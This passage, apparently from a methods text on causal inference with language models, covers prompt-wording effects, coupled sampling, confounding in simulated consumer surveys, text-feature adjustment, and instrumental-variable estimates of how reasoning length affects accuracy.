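A likely reason for the difference is that a knowledge question has a correct answer, which keeps the model's responses stable across wordings, whereas a choice between two baby names does not. Borderline loan decisions are probably somewhere in between. These figures also shouldn't be carried over directly because Messing's results concern the level of a score, but $t_W$ concerns the treatment effect. If a wording raises approvals by 10 points both with and without the religious sentence, the effect of the sentence hasn't changed. A model can therefore be very sensitive to wording in general while $t_W$ for a particular treatment is small, and the reverse is also possible. The researcher can find out how large $t_W$ is only by running the treatment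 in several wordings.

### Learning from prompts that software has edited

Prompt optimisers are programs that revise a prompt repeatedly to improve a model's score, and their logs contain thousands of edits with the score before and after. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed 2,095 successive pairs of prompts from one optimiser, DSPy, and used 17,708 pairs from two others as a looser check. They adjusted for the state of the prompt before each edit and corrected for the number of tests. Four associations survived:

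| Change to the prompt | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More redundant or irrelevant material | Sequential reasoning | −6.0 points |
| More encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential reasoning | +6.2 points |
| Added directives such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Added requests to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 points |

As Gong and Wen say, these are not effects in the sense of the loan experiment. The optimiser chose the edits, and it tends to add directives after a prompt has failed, much as the loan officers in the earlier example added a favourable sentence mostly for sound applicants. It also makes several edits at once. In 24% of the pairs, for instance, it added "make sure to" directives together with requests for step-by-step reasoning.

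The individual results are also less firm than they appear in the table. The mathematics result comes mainly from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points, compared with −1.9 on the other dataset. Gong and Wen check the first row using word count, which doesn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings of the prompts, but in sequential tasks longer prompts were associated with larger gains (+9.7 points), the opposite sign to the first row. The four associations are best used as candidates to test in an experiment that inserts one directive at random and changes nothing else.

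### Sharing the random draws between conditions

The two runs in a matched pair can differ by chance because each has its own random draws. Coupled sampling removes much of this difference by using the same draws in both conditions. Suppose the model decides in a single token, and approves an application with probability 0.62 with the religious sentence and 0.55 without it. The draw can be represented as a random number between 0 and 1, with approval whenever the number is below the approval probability. If both conditions share the number, they disagree only when it falls between 0.55 and 0.62. This happens in 7% of pairs, and in all of them the sentence changes a rejection to an approval. With separate draws, 28% of pairs change from rejection to approval and 21% change the other way. The average effect is 7 percentage points in both cases, but sharing the draw reduces the variance of a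 single pair's difference from 0.48 to 0.07.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, prove the general relation. If $R_1$ and $R_0$ are the two outcomes, then

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R_1 - R_0) = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R_1 - R_0) + 2\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R_1, R_0)$$

Coupling therefore helps whenever the shared draws make the two outcomes positively correlated. The experiments compared models rather than prompts. On college computer science questions, coupling reduced the number of samples needed to compare Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters by 40% at the same precision, and by up to 75% for very similar models. It gave essentially no gain for very different models. Coupling should work well when one model is given two nearly identical prompts, at least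 for short answers. The gain will probably fade in a long chain of thought, because the same draws apply to different sentences once the two texts diverge.

Coupling reduces only the last term of the variance formula. In the design with ten wordings and five samples, removing that term completely would lower the standard error only from 0.0224 to 0.0218. Coupling helps much more when the researcher wants the effect on one application in one wording, because the first two terms then drop out. If the decision is a single token and the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can subtract one probability from the other instead of sampling.

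Researchers usually couple two runs by giving them the same random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. This works when both runs begin at the first token of the answer. It fails if the researcher restarts from the middle of a text, because the original run had already used some of its draws by that point. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, solve this by storing the generator's state at every token, so they can change a word in a finished text and regenerate the rest with the original draws. If nobody stored the draws, the researcher has to infer them, as Ravfogel and colleagues do.

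### Which claims depend on the sampler

Coupling leaves the approval rate in each condition unchanged, so the average effect does not depend on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, but claims about pairs of runs do. In the example above, the sentence changed the decision in 7% of pairs with shared draws and in 49% with separate ones. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found a similar problem when ranking models by how often each one beats the others. In a three-model example they constructed, the model that ranks last with separate draws ranks first with shared draws, and more data would not make the two rankings agree.

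The problem is more serious when there are more than two options, because different samplers can then share their draws in different ways. Suppose the model can approve an application, refer it to a human or reject it. Without the religious sentence the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and with it they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If the model rejected an application in one run without the sentence, whether it would have referred that application with the sentence depends on which sampler was used.

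One kind of sampler lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the one where a random number lands. If the order is approve, refer, reject, the rejection zone runs from 0.6 to 1 in both conditions, so every draw that led to rejection would still do so in the other condition. If the order is approve, reject, refer, a quarter of those draws would lead to referral instead. With the Gumbel method, which adds a random number to each option's score, about 9% would. Ordinary runs can't show which answer is right, because within each condition all three samplers produce the same set of probabilities.

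Ravfogel and colleagues justify the Gumbel method by its precedent in research on human choice, and don't claim to have discovered it in the model. One argument for the method is that it has counterfactual stability, which means that the original token changes only if some other token has become relatively more likely. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge criticism that this property must be justified separately in each application, and that common settings which exclude unlikely tokens can violate it. The method also favours the original outcome. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that it always increases the probability of the token the model produced. A finding that the applicant would have been rejected anyway may therefore be partly due to the method.

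Chatzi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B-Instruct for bias by having it invent 114 people, then changing each person's sex and regenerating what followed with the original random draws. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men, although men and women had the same median income in the original data. The average change should be the same with fresh draws, but the finding about most individuals depends on how the sampler pairs the two versions of each person.

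A researcher who runs the model on their own computer, knows the sampler's code and has stored the random draws can work out what the model would have produced under the other prompt. PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses the Gumbel method by default, according to Corvelo Benz and colleagues. But a bank that has only the text of a hosted model's decision would have to assume a sampler before it could tell an applicant that one sentence changed the decision.

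## When one change to a prompt changes other things

If a coin toss decides which applications contain the religious sentence, the sentence is unrelated to the applicants' finances. But the model may infer more than religion from it. After reading that an applicant attends a Baptist church, a model may also treat the applicant as older, married or Southern, because these facts often occur together in the text it learned from. The sentence also makes the application longer and adds a personal detail to the financial figures. The difference in approval rates still measures the effect of adding the sentence, which may not be the effect of religion.

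### Simulated shoppers

A clear case comes from market research, where companies and academics use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, tested how well this works for demand curves, which show how many people would buy a product at each price. They priced 40 supermarket products, such as Coca-Cola and Tylenol, at 11 levels each, from zero to twice the regular price. They prompted GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to answer as a grocery store customer deciding whether to buy the product, and sampled 50 answers for each product and price, 22,000 in all. They also surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, showing each person all 40 products at random prices, and kept the answers of 991.

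People bought less as the price rose, but the model's demand curve was an inverted U that peaked at mid-range prices. The shape remained when the researchers excluded the price of zero, which shoppers rarely see.

Gui and Toubia tested what else the price had changed by giving the model prompts with a blank to fill in. Higher current prices in the prompt led the model to fill in higher values for the price the customer had paid last time, the number of days until the product expired, and the price of a competing product. Changing one price tag in a real store changes none of these things.

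Such assumptions could produce the odd curve. A very cheap carton of milk is less tempting if it is about to expire, and an expensive one looks more reasonable if its rivals are expensive too. Gui and Toubia write the purchase decision as $Y = \beta D + U$, where $D$ is the price, $\beta$ is its effect and $U$ is everything else that bears on the decision. A line fitted to the answers then has the slope

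$$b = \beta + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(U, D)}{\operatorname{Var}(D)}$$

Suppose that each extra dollar lowers the chance of a purchase by 5 percentage points when everything else stays the same. If the assumptions that come with each dollar raise the chance by 7 points, the slope is +2, and demand appears to rise with the price. (The study shows both the assumptions and the curve, but it doesn't test whether the first causes the second.)

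Gui and Toubia call this confounding. The term applies only when a run of the model is used to simulate a store, where the rival's price should not depend on the price the experimenter chooses. Within the run itself, nothing confounds the stated price, because the researchers set it. The rival's assumed price is a consequence of the stated price, so it is a mediator.

### One prompt, two questions

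Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguity. "The product is priced at $8" could mean that someone set the price to $8, whatever it would otherwise have been. It could also mean that the price happens to be $8, which is a clue to the kind of store and what its competitors charge. In Pearl's notation, the first reading corresponds to $P(Y \mid do(D = 8))$ and the second to $P(Y \mid D = 8)$.

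Their proof that no model can overcome this is short. If a researcher uses the same prompt for two questions that have different correct answers, the model must respond to both in the same way, so it gets at least one of them wrong. The proof does not rule out a model that always adopts the first reading, which would suit a researcher who only ever wants that reading. The further claim that models lean towards the second reading rests on a plausibility argument (most training text describes the world as it is, not the results of experiments) and on the curves.

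One remedy is to state the other facts in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer them. Giving each simulated customer an age, income, occupation and so on improved the curves but didn't fully correct them. Stating the competitor's price caused a new problem. When the prompt for Coca-Cola said that a similar product cost $8.26, the simulated customers bought the Coke if it cost that much or less and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers are less attentive to prices, and many wouldn't know what the other product cost.

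This happens because the model receives the fact before it answers. An analyst of survey data can adjust for income after people have answered, which can't affect what they said. A fact in a prompt, however, can affect the model's answer, and the model may give it far more weight than a person would. Psychologists call this kind of overweighting focalism.

Gui and Toubia also added facts gradually, using data from real people who had taken the same pricing survey. With 14 demographic facts, the simulated purchase rates differed from the real ones by an average of 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money cut the error to 0.097, but adding further psychological scores raised it to about 0.20. Focalism may explain the rise, but the researchers added the scores in only one order, and the largest single increase came with the score for risk aversion.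 Some scores may be misleading for grocery shopping regardless of how many others are included.

Extra detail can also make a prompt more ambiguous. Suppose a prompt describes a customer who has just read an article on sugar and health and then sees a Coke with a stated sugar content and price. The experimenter might have varied the article, the sugar content or the price, and each possibility is a different causal question.

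As a remedy, Gui and Toubia favour telling the model about the experiment. In their revised prompt, they explain that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60% across a series of OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini (trained it further) on the human survey answers for three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. In some versions they added 10,000 Amazon shopping records, which include purchases but not decisions against buying.

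| Further training | Error with the ordinary prompt | Error with the design stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, ordinary prompt | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, design stated | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, ordinary prompt | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, design stated | 0.145 | 0.120 |

An error of 0.532 is very poor, because guessing a purchase rate of 50% for every product at every price could not be off by more than 0.5. Stating the design helps, but training on real answers helps much more, and after that training, stating the design reduces the error only a little, from 0.134 to 0.113. Stating the design matters most when the training data include the Amazon records, where changing only the test prompt cuts the error from 0.233 to 0.126.

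It is less clear that the randomisation caused the gain. The revised prompt is also much longer than the ordinary one, and it gives the model the role of an expert in predicting customers rather than that of a customer. The expert role alone might account for some of the gain.

### Predicting people or describing the model

Whether the model's assumptions are a problem depends on what the researcher wants to know. Lin distinguishes studies that describe how a model behaves from studies that use it to simulate people. The same experiment can succeed as a description of the model but fail as a simulation of people.

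Suppose a model buys a product in 30% of runs at $4 and 50% at $8, while people buy it 80% of the time at $4 and 55% at $8. If a seller's customers are shopping agents built on this model, with prompts like those in the experiment, raising the price from $4 to $8 will increase the purchase rate by 20 percentage points. The agents may buy more at $8 because they infer from the $4 price that the product is about to expire, but they will make the same inference in the market, so this is part of the effect. A seller with human customers who raised the price because of these runs would see the purchase rate fall by 25 points. More runs would not reveal the mistake, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the effect on agents.

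When the target is human behaviour, a faithful simulation should reproduce the inferences people draw from a price, for example that an expensive wine is probably good. Bias comes instead from changes that the real experiment would rule out, such as a change in what the customer paid last month.

The loan study works the same way. If the bank uses the model to decide, and the model treats churchgoers as older and reacts to their supposed age, then real applicants gain or lose by this, and a study of the bank's system should count it. If a researcher instead wants to predict how human loan officers would react, and the officers have the applicant's date of birth in front of them, the supposed age is a source of error. (A regulator might ask how much of the model's reaction comes from the supposed age, which is a question about mediation.)

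The two aims also require different prompts. Telling the model that the price is random may help it predict people, but it would spoil a study of shopping agents, whose real prompts contain no such statement. In the loan study, a note that religion was assigned at random would make it fairly obvious that the study is testing for discrimination. To learn how a deployed model reacts, the researcher should give it the same fields as a real application. With fewer fields, the model has to guess more about the applicant, so the religious sentence may convey more than it would in a real application.

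### Features that come together in a text

A change to a prompt can also alter several features of the text at once, before the model infers anything. Lin gives the example of a study that compares cultures by prompting a model in Chinese and in English. The language changes along with the culture, and if one prompt is longer, the difference in the answers may only reflect the difference in length.

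The cleanest solution is to randomise the features separately. The political scientists Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer did this in a survey about American support for protesters in Hong Kong. They wrote about 15 short passages for each of seven themes, such as the protesters' bravery or past American commitments to Hong Kong, and joined two or three passages at random for each reader. Because the themes varied independently, they could estimate each theme's effect with an ordinary regression.

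Often the researcher can't take the text apart like this. In an earlier study, Fong and Grimmer showed 1,886 people biographies of congressional candidates from Wikipedia and asked them to rate each candidate from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Suppose we want to know how a military background affects the rating. Biographies that mention one also tend to differ in education, family details and length. Having a language model write the biographies doesn't solve this, because a model asked to describe a veteran will also include other features that tend to accompany veterans in its training text.

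Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to separate such features statistically. It relies on the fact that a model whose weights are public lets the researcher read off the numbers it computes while it writes. These numbers, its internal representation, determine the text, so they contain information on every feature of the text, including those nobody thought to record. The procedure is as follows:

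1. Have an open model write the biographies, or have it repeat existing ones word for word, and save its internal representation of each. With Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, this can be the 4,096 numbers in the last hidden layer at the final token.
2. Assign the biographies to readers at random and collect the ratings.
3. Code each biography for the feature of interest, for instance by searching for "military", "veteran" and "army".
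4. Train a neural network to compress the representation into a summary, and to predict from the summary how readers would rate the biography with the feature and without it.
5. Using other data, estimate from the same summary how likely the biography is to have the feature. This probability is the propensity score.
6. Combine the predictions on data that neither model has seen, and average over biographies.

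Predicting both the outcome and the treatment with flexible models, and then combining them so that small errors in either do little harm, is known as double machine learning. If $f$ is the summary of a biography, $\mu_1(f)$ and $\mu_0(f)$ the predicted ratings with and without the feature, and $\pi(f)$ the propensity score, each biography with $T = 1$ (military) or $T = 0$ (not) contributes

$$\mu_1(f) - \mu_0(f) + \frac{T\,(Y - \mu_1(f))}{\pi(f)} - \frac{(1 - T)\,(Y - \mu_0(f))}{1 - \pi(f)}$$

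The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the others correct it using the prediction error. Suppose a veteran's predicted rating is 60 with the military background and 54 without it, the actual rating is 66, and the propensity score is 0.25. The biography's contribution to the average is 6 + 6/0.25 = 30. If the score were 0.01, the contribution would be 6 + 6/0.01 = 606, and a few such biographies would dominate the average.

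The method needs the summary because the full representation determines the text, and therefore whether the biography mentions the military. Given the full representation, the propensity score is always 0 or 1, and no biography without the feature is comparable to one with it, which statisticians call a failure of overlap. The summary avoids this by keeping only what helps predict the ratings beyond the feature itself. Some earlier methods also trained their summary to predict the feature, which pushes the scores back towards 0 and 1.

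### When the method works

The method assumes that texts are randomly assigned, which is easy to satisfy. It also assumes that the text alone determines whether the feature is present, so all readers would agree on it. When readers disagree, an extension by Imai and Nakamura uses the actual feature as an instrument for the perceived one. Finally, the method assumes that the other features that influence readers are also in the text and can be captured by a much smaller set of numbers.

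The model must also write deterministically, which usually means at temperature zero. Otherwise the random draws add features to the text that the saved numbers don't reflect. This requirement applies only to the model that writes the text, so the earlier advice to sample decisions at an ordinary temperature still holds for the reader.

The most demanding assumption is separability, which requires being able to change the feature of interest without changing the others that matter. In "He is a lawyer", the pronoun can change while the profession stays the same. In "Mr. Park loves his children", changing "Mr." to "Mrs." also requires changing "his" to "her", so one cannot measure the effect of the title alone. Similarly, in the loan study, one cannot measure the effect of being Baptist while holding constant whether the applicant is Christian, because every Baptist is a Christian.

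Imai and Nakamura tested the method on 4,000 biographies written by Llama 3. They generated the ratings from a formula, so they knew the true effect, which was between 10 and 20 in every test. In one set of tests, the feature of interest was military background, which is separable from the confounding features (a topic and the text's sentiment). In the other, the feature and the confounder were topics that shared many words. The table shows the average error of each method and how often the new method's 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

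| Features separable? | Strength of confounding | Error of the plain difference | Error of the new method | Interval contains the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Weak | 3.61 | −0.33 | 94% |
| Yes | Moderate | 7.95 | −1.07 | 95% |
| Yes | Strong | 86.0 | −14.6 | 88% |
| No | Weak | 2.20 | 3.23 | 0% |
| No | Moderate | 4.39 | 6.70 | 0% |
| No | Strong | 44.0 | 76.3 | 0% |

The method removes most of the error when the features are separable and confounding is weak or moderate. Under strong confounding, it still does far better than the plain difference, but its average error of about −15 is as large as the effect. When the features are not separable, it does worse than making no adjustment. The tests used a single set of biographies in each case and redrew only the noise in the ratings, so they don't show how much the results would vary with other texts.

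Researchers therefore need a way to detect a lack of separability. In the simulations, propensity scores close to zero indicated the problem. A second diagnostic is a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much the range of the summary depends on the feature, where 0 is ideal. The most direct test of separability is to have a person or a model edit only the feature in each text. The researcher then collects new ratings and checks whether the estimate stays about the same, which requires another round of data collection.

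On the real Wikipedia biographies, the method estimated that a military background raises the rating by 4.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two earlier methods, which learn their summaries from a separate language model called BERT, gave −4.3 and +45.7. The second is hardly believable on a 100-point scale. The Hong Kong surveys are a better test because regression on their randomised themes fairly approximates the true effect, which is unknown for the biographies. For American commitments in the first survey, the regression gave 5.2 points and the new method 6.2, while the BERT methods gave 26.6 and 24.4. In the second survey, all the estimates were between 1.7 and 2.8, although the new method's interval included zero, unlike the regression's.

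### Treating the whole prompt as the cause

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, also use double machine learning, but their goal is to choose the best prompt for each problem in mathematics, charting or data analysis without trying every prompt on it. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and reduce it to between 10 and 30 components. These components together are the treatment, and the problem is the potential confounder, because a prompt that has mostly been used on easy problems will look better than it is.

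The method predicts both the score $Y$ and the prompt's components $z$ from the problem $x$, then relates what is left over of each:

$$Y - E[Y \mid x] = \theta(x)^{\top}\,(z - E[z \mid x]) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta(x)$ describes how the components affect the score on problems like $x$. The equation doesn't separate one feature of a prompt from another. If the stricter prompts are also longer, a component may reflect both strictness and length, and its coefficient is then their combined effect. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to pick a prompt, but it doesn't show which part of the prompt affected the score. Imai and Nakamura instead focus on one feature and treat the rest of the text as the source of confounding.

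Chen and colleagues' data also contain little of the confounding they set out to remove. On mathematics, they ran all 201 prompts on all 185 problems, so no prompt had an easier set than another. Subtracting each problem's expected score can still reduce noise. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the agreement between predicted and actual rankings on new prompts and problems improved consistently but from a very low base, rising from 0.04 to 0.06 for mathematics, from 0.10 to 0.13 for charts and from 0.13 to 0.15 for data analysis. The prompts chosen with the method's help scored 90.0% on 300 mathematics problems, against 89.3% for the best competing method, a difference of two problems.

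### Checking for unintended changes

Researchers can use blanks like those in the shopping study as a routine check. For the loan study, the researcher lists facts that the application doesn't state and the religious sentence shouldn't affect, such as the applicant's age, home state and household size. The model then fills in these blanks for each application, with and without the sentence. It should do this in separate runs from the loan decisions, since a question about age would draw attention to age.

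If the sentence raises the average filled-in age from 41 to 52, the model associates churchgoing with age, but it may still ignore age when it decides on the loan. One follow-up is to state the same age in both versions and see whether the effect of the sentence shrinks, although the model may then give the stated age too much weight, as with the competitor's price in the Coca-Cola prompt. If the filled-in facts don't change, that is reassuring only about the facts on the list.

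A placebo edit helps separate the effect of a feature from the effect of changing the text's surface. It has the same length, position and form as the treatment but lacks the feature of interest. For example, "The applicant attends a pottery class" could be a placebo for "The applicant attends a Baptist church". The researcher should measure length in tokens, because sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. Suppose the model approves 55% of applications with no extra sentence, 58% with the pottery sentence and 62% with the church sentence. The church sentence raises approvals by 7 points, and the pottery sentence raises them by 3. A bank that wants to know what happens when applicants mention their church should report the 7 points, while someone who wants to know whether religion matters more than another personal detail should report the 4-point difference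 between the two sentences.

A single placebo is not enough, because a pottery class also suggests things about a person, such as spare time and money. With 19 placebos, the researcher can see how much approvals generally vary with personal details. If religion were like any other personal detail, the religious sentence would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20.

The same check would settle the doubt about Gui and Toubia's revised prompt. A placebo version would keep the expert role and the description of the survey, but replace the statement about random prices with one of equal length on another topic, such as how the survey company recruits respondents. If the placebo reduced the error just as much, the statement about random prices would not explain the improvement.

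## Using an instruction as an instrument

To test whether more reasoning makes a model's answers better or worse, a researcher can randomly assign an instruction that changes their length. Simply comparing long answers with short ones isn't enough, because the two groups come from different questions and from attempts that went differently.

### Why long answers are often wrong

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four reasoning models attempt 150 competition mathematics problems three times each, then sorted each model's 450 answers into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in the third and fourth groups, where answers averaged 246 and 322 words, but only 44.4% of the time in the longest group, which averaged 4,525 words. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell from a peak of 91.1% to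 24.4%. The pattern was weaker in the other two models. QwQ-32B fell from 93.3% to 73.3%, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking was still right 84.4% of the time in its longest group.

Harder problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so these figures don't show that DeepSeek-R1 would do better if someone stopped it after 400 words. Zhai and colleagues interpret an unusually long answer from DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that the model is struggling, and don't claim that the length causes the errors. A limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may also have contributed to the drop, if it cut off some of the longest attempts before they reached a result.

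Running the same question many times removes the differences between questions, but some attempts at a question still go worse than others. Wang and Reid (2026) addressed this in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* by sampling 25 models repeatedly and matching pairs of answers to the same question that followed the same plan, with one answer at least 1.5 times as long as the other. Another language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, but the relationship was close to zero with the plan held fixed. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answer was right 0.5 percentage points less often (95% interval 0 to 1.0). The exception was DeepSeek's own R1-Distill models, which were right 1.9 points more often with the longer answer. Models that other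 developers trained from the same base and teacher with the same recipe showed almost no gain.

However, matching on the plan leaves out one possible benefit of length, which is that a model allowed to write more might abandon a bad plan and try another. An instrumental-variable estimate includes this benefit because it uses all the variation in length that the researcher's instruction creates, and only that variation.

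### The Wald ratio

Let $Z = 1$ if the prompt asks for long reasoning and $Z = 0$ if it asks for short reasoning. Let $L$ be the number of steps the model writes, and $Y = 1$ if its answer is correct. For now, assume that every step has the same effect $\beta$ on accuracy:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta L + U$$

Here $U$ is everything else that affects the answer, including the difficulty of the question. A regression of $Y$ on $L$ gives the wrong slope because $L$ and $U$ are related. The instruction is not related to $U$, for two reasons. Random assignment gives both arms the same mixture of questions, and under the exclusion restriction the instruction has no effect of its own on $U$. If we average the equation within each arm and subtract, $\alpha$ and the average of $U$ cancel:

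$$E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0] = \beta\,\big(E[L \mid Z=1] - E[L \mid Z=0]\big)$$

Dividing by the difference in length gives the Wald ratio, named after the statistician Abraham Wald:

$$\beta = \frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[L \mid Z=1] - E[L \mid Z=0]}$$

The numerator is the instruction's effect on accuracy, and the denominator is the first stage. Here is an invented example, in which half of the questions are easy and half are hard:

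| Question | Reasoning requested | Steps written | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Short | 2 | 0.90 |
| Easy | Long | 8 | 0.84 |
| Hard | Short | 6 | 0.50 |
| Hard | Long | 12 | 0.44 |

On average, the request for long reasoning raises the number of steps from 4 to 10 and lowers accuracy from 0.70 to 0.64. The ratio is −0.06/6 = −0.01, so each extra step lowers accuracy by one percentage point. A line fitted to steps and accuracy in the same four rows has a slope of about −0.038, which is almost four times too steep because the hard questions have both more steps and more errors.

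Random assignment and the first stage are easy to secure here, but the exclusion restriction is doubtful. Wang and Reid object to length prompts on exactly this point, because such a prompt changes what kind of reasoning the model produces as well as how many tokens it uses. (A fourth assumption, monotonicity, becomes necessary when the effect of a step differs between questions.)

The first token of the reasoning can also serve as an instrument. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) examined this token on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" tended to be longer than reasoning that began with "To" or "First". The difference persisted when the researchers forced each of the four openings on every question, so the opening itself affects length, which is the first stage an instrument needs. "Okay" makes no request, so it is less likely than "reason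 in fifteen steps" to hint that a question is difficult. It might still change the style of reasoning, which could affect accuracy regardless of length.

### Two-stage least squares and weak first stages

The Wald ratio compares two instructions. Two-stage least squares extends it to several, and lets the researcher account for other variables such as the question and the wording. The first stage is a regression of length on the instructions. It gives every answer a predicted length, which in the invented example is 4 steps for all answers in the short arm and 10 for all answers in the long arm. The second stage is a regression of accuracy on the predicted length. With instructions $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ added to a baseline prompt, and a separate constant for each question $q$, the two stages are

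$$\hat{L} = a_q + c_1 Z_1 + c_2 Z_2, \qquad Y = \alpha_q + \beta \hat{L} + e$$

The predicted lengths vary within a question only because of the instruction, so struggling attempts no longer distort the slope. In the example, the second stage fits a line through accuracy 0.70 at 4 steps and 0.64 at 10 steps, and the slope is again −0.01. It's best to use software that performs both stages together, because running the second regression by hand gives the right slope but the wrong standard error. It computes the residuals from the predicted lengths instead of the actual ones. The standard errors should also account for repeated runs of the same question.

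A single slope can be misleading when the effect of each extra word of reasoning changes with length. In one experiment in *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), researchers switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words on algorithmic tasks, such as working out whether a path connects two points in a network. On two of the tasks, limits of 50 and 100 words closed only part of the accuracy gap between answering with and without reasoning, while 200 words gave near-perfect accuracy on inputs of size 101. More reasoning helps here only until the model has enough words to finish the procedure. An average effect per word would therefore understate the benefit below that point and overstate it above. When there are several instructions, the researcher should also calculate a separate Wald ratio for each neighbouring pair.

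If the instruction hardly changes the length, the denominator of the ratio is close to zero. Suppose the standard error of the accuracy difference is 0.02. The standard error of the effect per step is then about 0.003 with a first stage of 6 steps, but 0.04 with a first stage of half a step, which is four times the effect in the example. The estimated first stage may also have the wrong sign, which would reverse the sign of the result. With many weak instruments, the two-stage least squares estimate also moves closer to the ordinary regression estimate, because the first stage fits chance variation in length that is related to $U$.

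A common rule of thumb requires a first-stage F-statistic above 10, although many econometricians now consider this too lenient. The Anderson–Rubin test avoids the problem by never dividing by the estimated first-stage effect. The researcher picks a candidate value $\beta_0$, calculates $Y - \beta_0 L$ for every answer, and checks whether its average differs between the arms. For $\beta_0 = -0.01$ in the example, the averages are 0.70 + 0.04 and 0.64 + 0.10, both 0.74. For $\beta_0 = -0.03$ they are 0.82 and 0.94, so with enough data the test would reject that value. The confidence interval consists of all the values that the test does not reject. When the first stage is very weak, this interval can be infinitely wide, which correctly reflects how little information the data contain.

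A weak first stage is less of an obstacle with a model than with people, because it is easier to run a model more times than to recruit more participants. A more forceful instruction can also strengthen the first stage, but it is riskier. "You must write at least thirty steps, and check each one" will add more steps than "take your time", but the request to check is a second treatment, which could affect the answer independently of the number of steps.

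### Whose effect the ratio measures

The effect of a step probably differs between questions. If the instruction adds $\Delta_i$ steps on question $i$, and each of those steps changes accuracy by $\beta_i$, then the Wald ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_i \beta_i \Delta_i}{\sum_i \Delta_i}$$

The instrumental variable estimate is an average of the effects, weighted by how much the instruction changes the length of the response to each question. Questions whose responses don't change in length get no weight. In the draft lottery study, each complier counted equally because a man either served or did not, but here a question whose response gains ten steps counts five times as much as one whose response gains two.

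The weights can determine the sign of the estimate. Suppose a test has equal numbers of planning and recall questions. The instruction adds 10 steps to each planning question, where each step raises accuracy by 2 points, and 2 steps to each recall question, where each step lowers accuracy by 5 points. The Wald ratio is (20 − 10)/12, or about +0.8 points per step, while the plain average of the two effects is −1.5. The ratio is the average effect of the steps that this instruction adds, whereas the plain average is the effect of adding one step to every question.

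Monotonicity is the assumption that the instruction never moves the length in the wrong direction. Without it, some weights are negative, and the ratio can fall outside the range of the real effects. Suppose the instruction adds 8 steps to half of the questions, where each step lowers accuracy by 1 point. It removes 4 steps from the other half, where each step lowers accuracy by 3 points. Accuracy falls by 8 points in the first half and rises by 12 in the second, an average gain of 2 points. The average length also rises by 2 steps, so the Wald ratio is +1 point per step, even though every step lowers accuracy.

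In most studies of people, researchers have to assume monotonicity. With a model, the researcher can run each question fifty times under each instruction and compare the lengths. A higher average on every question doesn't prove that no run became shorter. A stricter check is to compare the share of runs with more than five steps, more than ten, or more than any other number. If the instruction never shortens a run, none of these shares can fall.

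The choice of baseline also matters. In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, GPT-5.2's reasoning under a plain "think step by step" prompt grew roughly in proportion to input size. Compared with that prompt, a request for exactly 200 words would probably lengthen the reasoning on small inputs and shorten it on large ones. Comparing requests for 200 and 50 words is much less likely to shift length in opposite directions on different inputs.

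The same runs show which questions the estimate applies to. If a quarter of the questions account for most of the added steps, a report should describe those questions. Researchers may want to drop questions where the instruction doesn't change the number of steps, but they should use separate pilot runs to identify them. Otherwise they will tend to keep questions where the number of steps rose by chance.

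### A test on questions without settled answers

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) analysed both assigned and realised length in the same data, and the results had opposite signs. The study starts from a theory about when to stop thinking, which holds that if you can't tell how reliable your evidence is, you should rely on the first few pieces of it. Applied to language models, the theory predicts that longer reasoning does harm on questions without a settled answer, compared with questions that have one. Bogdan registered this prediction and the test for it before collecting the main data.

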